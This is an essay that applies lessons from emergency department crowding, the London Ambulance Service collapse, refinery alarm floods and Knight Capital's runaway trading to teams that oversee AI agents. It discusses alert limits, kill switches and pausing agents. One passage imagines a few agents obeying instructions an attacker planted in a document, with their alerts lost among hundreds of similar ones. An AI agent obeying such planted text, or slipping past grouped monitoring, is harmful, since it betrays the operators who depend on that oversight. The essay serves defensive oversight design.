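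The crowding created more work. A new critical patient needed a space with particular equipment, so the staff had to move whoever was in it at very short notice, through a room they could hardly walk across. By then they were treating only patients whose lives were in danger, and they no longer knew how many patients they had or what was wrong with them. They felt in control again at about 22:00, when they knew which patients they had, where each one was, and had at least a vague idea of what was wrong with each.

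### What was visible before control was lost

The first phase of decompensation began before the shift, since the department was already using its hallway and critical care bays to make up for a shortage of hospital beds. The second phase began when space and stretchers ran out and the staff lost track of their patients. The case fits the pattern, except that the staff's understanding of the department collapsed while the results a hospital usually counts did not visibly change. Nemeth and colleagues knew of no adverse events from that evening, but this is weak evidence that nobody came to harm, because a team that doesn't know which patients it has would struggle to notice.

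Several signs were visible much earlier. At 15:00 there were already 15 boarders outside their unit and no free critical care bay, and stretchers later ran low. However, the department had started putting patients in the hallway several years before, and this had become normal. A full hallway probably no longer alarmed people, even though it meant that the department had used up part of its spare capacity before the evening's first critical patient arrived. An AI oversight team would be in the same position if its on-call reserve spent every day reviewing routine alerts.

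Hospitals are also reluctant to start their catastrophe plans without a clear external trigger. If the six critical patients had come from one bus crash, the hospital might have called in help at once, but they arrived one after another. An oversight team could avoid this problem by deciding in advance to begin emergency arrangements, whatever the cause, when the number of free investigators falls below a set minimum, such as two.

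The account is retrospective and gives no hourly counts of patients or staff. It also does not explain why control returned at 22:00. The decision to treat only life-threatening illness may have worked, or fewer patients may have arrived later in the evening.

### Taking margin from the next unit

The department could not fix the bed shortage that started its trouble, because the missing beds were elsewhere in the hospital. Boarding remains one of the largest contributors to crowding, according to the review *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding*. Load shedding has to free whatever is scarce, in this case beds, so turning away people with minor complaints would help little. *Emergency Department Crowding* (Morrison and Wears, 2011) cites a study of 4.1 million visits in Ontario, in which such patients added only 32 seconds per patient to the length of stay.

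*Colliding Dilemmas*, by Stephens, Woods and colleagues, examined how emergency departments and other hospital units deal with such shortages, and found that one unit can protect its spare capacity by using up another's. In one hospital, the intensive care unit delayed or refused patients until the emergency department had finished laboratory studies or intensive therapies, a practice that a rule requiring one nurse per patient may have encouraged. This preserved intensive care's spare capacity but left the emergency department caring for very sick patients. Research has also linked delayed transfers to worse outcomes for the critically ill.

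Emergency departments use similar tactics. Some refuse ambulances, which sends the load to neighbouring hospitals, and one moved admitted patients who were waiting for beds into the hallways of inpatient wards without asking. Stephens and colleagues call these strategies defensive and argue that, at best, they leave the hospital's total margin unchanged.

That seems too strict for the ward hallways. Where a patient waits can matter a great deal, although Morrison and Wears also object that the practice only moves the problem. Ten boarders in an emergency department can block the spaces that the next critical patients need, but if ten wards each take one, no ward loses much. One study of the practice found that moved patients had no worse outcomes. Stephens and colleagues themselves say defensive strategies may sometimes help, and they did not measure a whole hospital's margin before and after.

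Units can also create spare capacity without taking it from others. One emergency department set up a separate area for psychiatric patients, where one nurse could monitor up to six. Another gave up one of its five treatment areas to boarders, and the inpatient services agreed to staff it. Such agreements take effort to arrange, and a shared reserve can still fill up, as the boarders' unit did by 15:00 on the day of the free fall.

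Units are tempted to act defensively when one has authority over a task and another is responsible for it. Emergency departments often remained responsible for patients bound for intensive care even though authority over those patients had moved to the intensive care unit. At an AI company, a platform group could similarly act defensively by refusing to accept an incident until the monitoring group had found its cause. This would keep the platform group's queue short, but the monitoring group would be busy diagnosing that incident when it should be watching for new ones.

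Separate performance targets can make this worse. Morrison and Wears describe a British rule requiring patients to leave the emergency department within four hours. Admissions and discharges then peaked sharply at four hours, and most of those admissions were to units that were effectively part of the emergency department.

### How London lost track of its ambulances

At 07:00 on Monday 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service fully switched to a computer system that chose which ambulance to send to each emergency. For months before that, the software had recorded calls and printed them on paper, while a small group for each of the city's three divisions corrected the vehicle records and overrode bad suggestions. That Monday the service stopped using the paper printouts, treated London as a single area and used only the ambulances that the software proposed. It also rearranged the control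 room and separated the people who allocated ambulances from those who spoke to crews by radio.

South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) reconstructs what followed. The software needed almost perfect information on where each ambulance was and whether it was free. It did not get this, because the radio network had blind spots, crews under pressure missed buttons, and some crews took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Early in the morning the load was light enough for staff to cope with the errors. As the number of incidents rose, the errors multiplied, and the new arrangement made them harder to spot and correct. Several problems then reinforced each other:

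- The software sent two ambulances to one incident or overlooked the nearest one. That left fewer ambulances for the next call, so the next choice was likely to be worse.
- Inconsistent records produced exception messages, which a person had to resolve. Unresolved messages generated more messages, the growing list slowed the software, and older entries scrolled off the top of the screen.
- Delays and wrong allocations frustrated the crews. The inquiry thought this might have led them to press buttons in the wrong order or swap vehicles more often, which would have made the records worse.
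- Callers whose ambulance had not come rang again. There were too few people to answer, and average ringing times peaked at around ten minutes, so new emergencies waited longer too.

Reducing a team's load is dangerous when the team doesn't know what it is discarding, and two attempts to do so had harmful side effects. Crews were told to use voice radio as little as possible. More of the computer's messages then reached the ambulances, but without conversations nobody corrected the wrong or duplicate allocations. At one stage somebody cleared the queue of exception reports to speed up the software, which probably increased the number of incidents with no ambulance on the way.

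The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*, published when the inquiry released its findings, said that some ambulances had taken several hours to arrive. Union representatives had said that people died because of the failure. The inquiry noted that no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death.

The inquiry's evidence is stronger than that from the hospital's free fall, because it included daily call volumes, ringing times and patient numbers. But the ambulance service had changed many things at once on 26 October. The inquiry could show how the problems made each other worse, but not how much of the delay each one caused, or whether keeping the paper records would have been enough to prevent the collapse.

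### Delay that creates demand

The Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament two days later that "exceptional circumstances" had led to the breakdown (Hansard, 1992). Tech Monitor reported that the system had crashed after 600 more emergency calls than the usual 2,300 or so. These accounts suggest that the team faced an unusual surge.

The inquiry found that the failure itself caused most of the surge in calls. On both 26 and 27 October the service carried fewer patients than its daily average for the month. After adjusting for repeat calls, the inquiry put the number of calls only 6% above average. If Tech Monitor's baseline is comparable, that accounts for about 140 of the 600 extra calls, and the other 460 or so would be duplicates and calls from people asking where their ambulance was.

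In San Francisco a car waiting for an answer sent no further confirmation requests, which limited the queue. London's callers had the opposite effect. Suppose that one worker can handle μ calls an hour and that λ new emergencies arrive each hour. Each of the n people still waiting rings again r times an hour, and a repeat call takes as long to handle as a new one. Calls then arrive at a rate of

λ + rn

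and the backlog tends to grow when this exceeds μ, which happens when

n > (μ − λ)/r

Suppose the worker can handle 20 calls an hour, 12 new emergencies arrive each hour, and each waiting person rings once an hour. The tipping point is eight people waiting, when calls arrive as fast as the worker can handle them. With five waiting, 17 calls arrive each hour and the worker can catch up, but with nine waiting, 21 arrive and the worker falls further behind, even though the rate of new emergencies has not changed. Without repeat calls, the worker could clear the same backlog of nine in a little over an hour.

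The formula also shows why a busy team is easily overwhelmed. If new emergencies rise from 12 to 16 an hour, the worker's spare capacity halves and the tipping point falls from eight people waiting to four. If a brief surge pushes the queue past that point, the team won't recover just because demand returns to normal. It has to add capacity or reduce repeat calls, perhaps by telling people when help will arrive.

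Software can repeat a request much faster than a worried caller can. An AI agent that resends an unanswered request every minute has an r of 60, so a single waiting agent would overload this worker. Automatically recognising duplicates would prevent that, but London's system did not identify every duplicate.

### Coping under pressure

A team can add to its own load by making different decisions under pressure, even if nobody calls twice. Morrison and Wears simulated this effect in an emergency department that sends patients to a hospital with a fixed number of beds. Extra patients arrive for ten hours, then arrivals return to normal. If pressure doesn't change the staff's decisions, the department recovers slowly, whether there are five or six extra patients an hour.

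The researchers then assumed that doctors decide differently once their workload is more than 5% above its normal peak. Perhaps out of caution, they admit some borderline patients they would otherwise send home. These patients wait in the department for a bed, which raises the workload and leads to more admissions. With five extra patients an hour, the simulated department still recovers in six or seven days. With six, which adds ten patients over the ten-hour surge, the number of patients keeps growing after the surge ends. Two more hospital beds prevent this, as does staff tolerating 8% extra work instead of 5% before their decisions change.

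Doctors in the model also wrongly discharge some patients, which temporarily relieves the department. The model leaves out the harm to those patients. This relief is worrying for an oversight team because a reviewer who shortens the queue by approving doubtful requests also gets immediate relief, and the harm appears later or somewhere else.

The exact thresholds apply only to the simulation. Practising emergency physicians suggested its parameters, and Morrison and Wears expected that other reactions in a real hospital would intervene before crowding grew without limit. Real records support the idea that small changes in demand can have large effects. Parnass, Levtzion-Korach and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating emergency department crowding with stochastic population models*, used five years of minute-by-minute data and found that 10% more arrivals triple the probability of overcrowding.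 This result does not establish that changes in doctors' decisions are the cause.

The staff's tolerance also hides how close they are to the limit. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, argues that systems are generally more brittle than their stakeholders realise, while responsible staff fill the gaps. Patterson and Wears (2015), in *Resilience and precarious success*, describe a children's cancer pharmacy that adapted this way when demand rose dramatically but its resources did not. In London, months of manual corrections may have made the dispatch system look readier than it was. A count of those corrections would have been a better guide to its readiness than the number of ambulances that arrived on time.

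People can also recover margin by reorganising their work, which workers in a simple queue don't do. London's control room went back to the semi-manual method on the afternoon of 27 October, with extra staff to answer calls, and this worked reasonably well for a week. Then, shortly after 2 am on 4 November, the software locked up. A programming error had used up a little memory each time an ambulance was sent out, and the backup did not take over. The staff checked recordings to make sure they had not lost any calls, then switched to paper, radio and telephone with little disruption. This failure did less damage than the earlier one, when the software kept running on bad data, partly because it happened at a quiet hour and there were extra staff.

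It is harder to establish how often such reorganisation succeeds. Morrison, in *Dynamics of How Adaptive Practices Bring Resilience to Emergency Departments*, observed resident physicians regularly improvising when several acute patients arrived at once. Researchers studied the free fall and the London failure because control was lost, so these cases don't show how many teams with equally little margin kept control. Back, Ross and colleagues (2017), in *Emergency Department Escalation in Theory and Practice*, noted that researchers had seldom studied whether hospitals' policies for surges in demand work.

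## Alarm floods in industrial control rooms

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than people can respond. London's ambulance controllers experienced a small one when exception messages scrolled off their screens. Refineries and chemical plants have had this problem for decades, and their engineers have agreed on how many alarms one person can handle, which makes control rooms a useful comparison for an AI oversight team.

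### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit of Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff shut that unit down, and the disturbance spread to others, including the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from the cracker's flare system and exploded. The blast injured 26 people, none seriously.

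The operators misunderstood the state of the plant for much of that time. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists among the causes a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering a distillation column and could not leave. As the pressure rose, relief valves sent material to the flare drum, a vessel that catches liquid before it can reach the flare. The drum overfilled, liquid entered a corroded outlet pipe meant for gas, and the pipe broke. The control screens gave no overview of the process, so the operators could not easily see that more was entering the column than leaving it.

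In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Of the 2,040 alarms in the system, 87% were high priority. The flare drum had a high-level alarm, but nobody acted on it in time. HSE also concluded that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

The flood was only one of several causes. The company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences and had maintained its equipment badly. The operators also had hours to find the shut valve before the final 11 minutes. A better alarm system would have given them a better chance of noticing the drum, but the valve and the pipe would still have needed repair.

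Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes the regulator's conclusions that operators should be able to tell safety-critical alarms from others, that there should be no more alarms than an operator can monitor, and that the safety of the plant should not ultimately depend on someone responding to an alarm. IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a report by an oil and gas producers' association, draws the last of these conclusions from an earlier accident, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where alarms also came faster than operators could respond.

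### How sensible alarms add up to a bad system

Engineers have usually chosen alarms one at a time. For each measurement, they ask whether an operator would want to know if it went too high or too low, and the answer is nearly always yes. On older control panels, every alarm needed its own lamp and wiring, so engineers had a reason to be selective. With computers, a new alarm costs almost nothing. Stanton notes in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that people first saw computer-based systems as a panacea, but the systems apparently made operators' work harder, partly by giving them even more information.

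Each of these choices is reasonable if the alarm sounds alone, but a plant's parts are connected. When a pump stops, the flow drops, the tank before it fills, the vessel after it empties and temperatures drift in both. This one fault can set off dozens of accurate alarms, none of which identifies the pump as the cause. This is a common-cause surge, like the robotaxis' requests during the San Francisco blackout, except that a single machine can produce it.

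Choosing priorities one at a time has a similar effect. An engineer risks little by marking an alarm as high priority, but may have to defend marking it as low after an accident. If alarms of each priority sounded in proportion to their numbers at Milford Haven, about 239 of the final 275 were high priority. Emerson, which makes control systems, gives about 5% as a typical target for high-priority alarms, which would have been about 14 of the 275.

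Operators also have to acknowledge alarms, usually by pressing a key that stops the sound or the flashing. If that takes two seconds, acknowledging 275 alarms takes more than nine of two operators' combined 22 minutes, not counting any time spent working out what the alarms mean. Stanton cites research showing that dangerous conditions can develop unnoticed when an alarm repeatedly switches on and off, because operators tend to acknowledge it before they find out why it is sounding.

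Some people respond to excessive alarms by turning the alarm system off. Before a gas well blew out at Pryor Trust in Oklahoma in 2018, both the day and night drillers had disabled the entire alarm system. IOGP thinks they probably did this to avoid excessive alerts, since the system would have produced many non-critical alarms in the 14 hours before the blowout. Leaving it on might not have helped, because the official investigation found that most of those alarms would not have warned of the gas entering the well.

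### Ten alarms in ten minutes

Research for HSE in 1998 concluded that the problems at Texaco were widespread in industry and preventable. The following year the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published EEMUA 191, guidance with numerical limits. *Alarm Systems* (2024) is its fourth edition. The International Society of Automation issued a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and revised it in 2016. According to *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015), regulators treat both documents as effectively mandatory in high-hazard industries.

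EEMUA 191 rates an operator's alarm load differently in steady operation and after a major upset. The table follows the version in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005), which fills two gaps in the original bands.

| Alarms in ten minutes | In steady operation | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
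| 2 to 5 | Possibly too demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Probably too demanding | Manageable unless several responses are complex |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Excessive, and the operator will probably abandon the system |

Even if the two operators at Milford Haven had split the alarms evenly, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes.

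For routine work, one operator can manage at most 12 new alarms an hour over the long term under both documents, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. A flood generally starts when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, counts it as over only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes, so that a brief lull does not split one flood into several. ISA-18.2 recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days.

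The limit of ten has some experimental support. In 2004 Reising, Downs and Bayn analysed videos of operators handling upsets in a realistic simulator and estimated that they took 49 seconds on average to respond to an alarm. Other research suggested that people should be busy for no more than 80% of their time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives 61 seconds per alarm, or about ten alarms in ten minutes.

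By the same estimate, responding individually to all 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken 3.7 hours of work, so finishing in 11 minutes would have required about twenty operators working without a break. Employing twenty would have been a poor solution, because most of the alarms probably resulted from a few faults. The operators needed to find those faults, and extra people each answering a different alarm might not have done so.

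### Fewer alarms, and fewer at once

Rationalisation means reviewing every alarm in a system and deciding whether it should exist. Human Factors 101 lists typical questions, including what the operator needs to do, how long they have, and what happens if they miss the alarm. If the operator's only response is to tell somebody else, the message can go to that person directly. Reviewers also set priorities for the alarms that remain.

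The answers depend on which operators the reviewers ask. Atkinson gave qualified operators the same simulated faults and had them rate how useful each alarm was. In one exercise with thirteen operators, two said that a particular alarm required action, three said it required a check, three said they merely noted it, and five said it was of little use. Across the two exercises, agreement between operators was below 0.2 on a scale from 0 (none beyond chance) to 1 (perfect). The operators had at least three years' experience and were working with familiar equipment.

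Suppression stops an alarm from reaching the operator while the condition behind it continues. One simple form is a short delay, which removes alarms from measurements that cross the limit only briefly. Another is a deadband, which keeps small ripples around the limit from setting off an alarm repeatedly. For example, an alarm that sounds when a tank is 80% full might not reset until the level falls to 77%. Operators can also "shelve" an alarm they already know about, which hides it for a limited time.

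More advanced methods use knowledge of the plant. State-based alarming turns off low-flow alarms in a unit that staff have shut down, because low flow is normal during a shutdown. Grouping replaces the alarms from several related sensors with a single one. If engineers know that a pump failure causes twelve other alarms, they can show the operator only the pump failure. But they have to work out these relationships correctly before an accident happens.

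### What the limits have achieved

Alarm management can greatly reduce the number of alarms during routine operation. Reising and Montgomery collected data from 37 operator consoles, mostly at North American refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes, and about a quarter averaged between one and two. Consoles with more thoroughly rationalised alarms tended to have lower rates. One site reduced its alarms to about 6% of the original number over roughly three years, even though it added equipment with new alarms. These results are probably better than the industry average, because companies had more data from their better consoles.

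Floods were far harder to prevent. All 37 consoles had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms, and 24 had at least one with more than 100. Two never went above 20, but they may have had no major upset during the study. Another site cut its average alarm rate by about 75% in six months but still had high rates after upsets. Removing a faulty alarm that sounds every day lowers the average rate, but it does little to prevent 200 accurate alarms from sounding together once a year.

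Compliance was poor elsewhere too. EEMUA recommends at most 144 alarms a day, but the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives daily averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Peaks ranged from 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes. Those figures are old, and the monthly data from a refinery in Ohio look much better, but that refinery had a fatal accident in 2022.

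The US Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes a fire on 20 September 2022. After a series of disturbances, liquid naphtha overflowed into a drum that was supposed to supply gas to the refinery's furnaces. Workers drained some of it onto the ground, and the vapour ignited, killing two of them, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. In the 12 hours before the fire, a console that normally had one operator received 3,712 alarms.

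The drum's high-level alarm, colour-coded as high priority, sounded at 6:10 pm. The board operators, who ran the unit from the control room, did not radio their colleagues outside until 6:17, and 55 alarms had arrived by then. The fire started at 6:46. The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow into the same drum. It should have been a clue to where the liquid was coming from, but the CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. At 6:30 it went off 22 times in one minute, so it looked like a nuisance alarm, which operators learn to ignore.

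The refinery already used priorities, shelving and state-based alarming. Earlier that evening, an operator had shelved the two high-level alarms on a tower that was filling with naphtha. The CSB concluded that deadbands and delays would have made the alarm flood more manageable and could have helped the operators stop the naphtha. This is plausible because both methods reduce repeated alarms but still let the first one through. But it is a judgement about one accident, and the CSB also found that the refinery had failed to install automatic protection after the drum overfilled in 2019.

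For most of 2022, this console had met the targets in ISA-18.2. It averaged about five alarms an hour in January and nine on the day before the fire. The standard's monthly target allows a console to be in flood one per cent of the time, or about seven hours, and a console can meet it even if all seven hours fall in one disastrous shift. The CSB therefore asked the International Society of Automation to add targets for single floods. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) records that the society agreed and submitted a plan but had not made the change by May 2025, and that the refinery's new owner now reviews floods every day.

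There is much less evidence on accidents than on alarm rates. Reising and Montgomery did not measure accidents, and investigations of single accidents cannot show that plants with fewer floods have fewer explosions. The strongest argument for the limits is that operators miss important alarms during floods, as they did in Wales and Ohio.

### An equivalent limit for alerts about AI agents

The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes should not carry over to an oversight team, because it depends on the 49 seconds a plant operator needs for each alarm. A team could use the same method to find its own limit by staging incidents, timing how long its members take to understand and resolve each alert, and leaving the same 20% of their time free. If a person can handle *h* alerts an hour without pausing, that person's flood limit is 0.8*h* alerts an hour.

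If reading an agent's records and deciding what to do takes ten minutes on average, one person could handle 4.8 alerts an hour, and a team of six about 29. That is a limit for emergencies. EEMUA's preferred routine rate is a tenth of its flood limit, which would be about three alerts an hour for this team. Staff who only review alerts could handle more than that, but if they routinely work near 29, they have no margin for a surge. Fatigue would lower both numbers.

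An average can also be misleading when a few alerts take far longer than the rest. If 19 out of 20 alerts take two minutes each and the other takes four hours, the mean is 14 minutes, and the single long investigation accounts for 86% of the work. Another four-hour investigation would raise the count only from 20 to 21 but would nearly double the workload. An oversight team should therefore set its limit in minutes of work as well as in number of alerts, and measure both over minutes or hours, not months.

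A limit is useful only if crossing it changes what the team does. Investigators thought that a shutdown would have been the right response at Milford Haven and Toledo. For AI agents, the equivalent might be to pause every agent running the affected software when alerts exceed the limit for ten minutes. Pausing them could set off a wave of alerts about unfinished jobs, just as a plant shutdown sets off alarms for low flow. The team would need to suppress those alerts in advance so that pausing the agents didn't initially add to its workload.

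Rationalisation, suppression and grouping are hard to apply to AI agents mainly because they all rely on knowing what an alarm means. A plant's engineers have drawings of every pipe and can work out what will happen when a pump stops. Accidents still surprise them, but usually because familiar faults, such as a stuck valve or an overfull drum, combine in new ways. An agent may fail in a way nobody has seen before, so nobody can say in advance what the right response is or which other alerts will follow. If the team removes every alert that has no known response, it may remove the first signs of a new kind of failure.

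Suppose a password expires and 300 agents report that they cannot open a file store. Grouping these alerts is sensible, and 296 of the agents only need the new password. The other four are trying to open the store because they are following instructions that an attacker planted in a document. Their alerts look the same, so they are grouped with the rest. A reviewer who opens ten of the 300 alerts at random has an 87% chance of missing all four. A reviewer who opens 100 would still miss all four about one time in five.

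A better check would use information that is not in the alerts. The team could renew the password for a few agents at a time and see which ones return to their assigned work. It could also compare each agent's request with its task, since an agent correcting a web page has little reason to open customer records. Software can make that comparison for all 300 agents, but only if someone has recorded each agent's task.

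## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a single fault caused unwanted trading at Knight Capital, a trading firm in New Jersey. People there noticed within minutes that something was wrong, but the trading continued for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

Knight executed share orders for retail brokers and handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The most detailed source on its failure is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), the software engineer John Allspaw warned against reading the order as an explanation of the accident. A regulator only has to compare a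 firm's actions with the rules, and the SEC left out what Knight's engineers saw and discussed that morning.

### One server out of eight

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. An old function in SMARS, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending the smaller orders once the customer's full order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would now send orders indefinitely if switched on.

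In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for retail investors due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag (a marker on an order) that had once activated it. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check, and nobody noticed. A flagged order would now run correctly on seven servers but start Power Peg on the eighth.

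The first warnings were automatic emails that Knight's systems began sending staff at about 8:01 am. The emails mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled", and the systems had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. According to the SEC, Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody used them later to diagnose the fault.

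The emails arrived at a rate of almost 11 every ten minutes, which would barely count as an alarm flood in a refinery. But they all reported the same error, so software could have grouped them into a single alert. Kitchen Soap asks whether staff had received such emails before and had any reason to trust them, but the public record doesn't answer this. The wording may not have helped, because a message saying that a function nobody had used for nine years was disabled doesn't sound very alarming.

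### From the opening bell to 10:15

The SEC gives few clock times after the market opened at 9:30, but journalists established some. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) compared the NYSE's minute-by-minute trading volume with the average of the previous seven days. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), reported when the exchange first phoned Knight. The last column of the table spreads the final loss evenly over the 45 minutes, at about $10.2 million a minute.

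| Time | Event | Loss at the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 | The first warning email arrives | None |
| 9:30 | The market opens and the unwanted orders begin | None |
| 9:33 | NYSE volume is 116% above its recent average | $31 million |
| 9:35 | NYSE officials phone Knight | $51 million |
| 9:58 | NYSE volume peaks at about six times its recent average | $286 million |
| 10:15 | NYSE volume is nearly back to normal | $460 million |

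The real loss grew less evenly than this, because trading was much heavier at 9:58 than at 9:31. Knight didn't know the full amount until it had sold the shares, some of which Goldman Sachs agreed to buy at a discount.

Much less is known about what Knight's staff were doing. Some employees sent alarmed messages to managers soon after the opening. Traders and supervisors then struggled to identify the faulty system, and Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software* reported that staff searched eight sets of software before finding the cause. Accounts differ on who ended the trading. The SEC writes that Knight stopped the orders, whereas the Journal's sources said the exchange called several times and then decided to shut the firm off.

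By the end, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 19,000 per order, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 of the stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. The slides *Complexity in Natural, Social and Engineered Systems*, which use Knight as an example of runaway automation, wrongly describe the 397 million as shares that Knight owned, when the figure counts purchases and sales together.

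The slides also give a loss of $484 million, which does not match the SEC's figure of over $460 million. Knight first announced a loss of $440 million (Popper, 2012, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*). By October it had raised this to $461.1 million (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*) and taken a separate $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position. The firm stayed open but needed a $400 million rescue that gave investors most of the company.

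### The repair that made things worse

During the 45 minutes, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Customers' orders still carried the flag, and without the new code it activated Power Peg on those servers too, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

The engineers' decision was reasonable given what they probably knew. Knight had just installed new software, something had gone wrong, and restoring the last working version is a standard response. Kitchen Soap objects that the SEC made this ordinary step look surprising. But a rollback is safe only if everything that interacts with the software is rolled back too, and the incoming orders were not. An oversight team could make the same mistake by restoring an older version of an AI agent while leaving it with the newer version's permissions.

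The SEC's order does not give the time of the removal, so readers cannot calculate from it how much of the loss the removal caused. The 9:58 peak in volume might have followed the removal, but volume could also have climbed without it, because Power Peg never finished an order and each new order added another stream of trades.

### Why nobody stopped the trading

Traders at other firms were baffled that Knight had not used a kill switch, a command that halts all of a firm's automated trading at once. David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a minute or two of unintended trading would have been surprising.

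Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the market open in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, they could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Their monitoring program had no automatic alerts and did not display position limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate.

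Even with a switch, somebody would have had to decide to use it. Stopping SMARS would have interrupted service to customers on the first day of a new programme, perhaps over a small fault. Allspaw, David Woods and colleagues call this a "sacrifice decision", in which an organisation accepts a sure loss to avoid a possibly greater one. Allspaw (2019) points out that observers condemned Knight for not stopping, then criticised the NYSE in July 2015 for halting its own trading for several hours over a technical fault. People who expect to be blamed for an unnecessary stop have a reason to investigate a little longer first. If the system stops by default, they no longer face that pressure because nobody has to choose to stop it.

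### Failure by tempo

Knight had a single incident to deal with, but its losses grew faster than its staff could diagnose the fault. This is failure by tempo. Suppose that a fault costs *r* dollars a minute, that the organisation can afford to lose *M* dollars, and that people need *T* minutes to understand and repair it. If they leave the system running while they work, they fail when

T > M/r

At a loss of $10.2 million a minute, a firm that could afford to lose $100 million would have had just under ten minutes to stop the trading. Knight's revenue for the previous quarter, $289 million, would have covered about 28 minutes of losses. The trading continued for about 40 minutes after the exchange's first call.

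More staff would have shortened *T*, but the loss would still have been large. Suppose the firm spent half of the 45 minutes searching through software, which extra people could have shared, and half on steps that had to happen in order, such as noticing the problem, testing an explanation and installing a repair. Doubling the staff would have cut the time to about 34 minutes and the loss to about $345 million. Even with unlimited staff, the firm would have lost $230 million. Extra engineers might also have tried more repairs on a system that none of them yet understood. One person with the means and authority to switch SMARS off at 9:35 could have held the loss to about $51 million without knowing what Power Peg was.

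For the same reason, the case is a poor example of decompensation, although the slides on complex systems present it alongside that pattern. It lacks the first phase, because Knight's staff never had the trading under control and there is no sign that they had been compensating for the fault before the market opened.

### Limits that Knight should already have had

US rules already required brokers to have automatic protection against this kind of loss. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required controls designed to block orders that would exceed "appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds". Brokers also had to block erroneous orders, including duplicates.

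Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. The account's positions grew to as much as $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales together. At their average rate of growth, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Enforcing a limit that low might have interrupted ordinary trading too, but a much higher one would still have saved the firm. If Knight had blocked new orders once the unwanted positions reached $500 million, the buildup would have stopped after about three and a half minutes at the same average rate. Assuming losses were proportional to the size of the positions, Knight would have lost about $35 million.

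The firm knew how to build such controls, because it had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one trading group. When Knight checked whether it complied with the rule, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. It had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes. Knight corrected that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

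Allspaw's objection to hindsight applies to some of the SEC's criticisms. For example, a second technician might also have overlooked the missed server. The case for an automatic limit is stronger because the limit does not depend on anyone predicting or finding the particular fault.

Runaway trading programs were also common enough to plan for. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) drew on interviews with more than 30 firms and specialists. Among those interviewed, every exchange and two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money had experienced at least one runaway program. One firm, while fixing the code behind its first incident, introduced the bug that caused its second. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies because each check delayed an order. The bank suggested that limits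 on order rates, positions and losses, together with a kill switch, might have contained Knight's loss.

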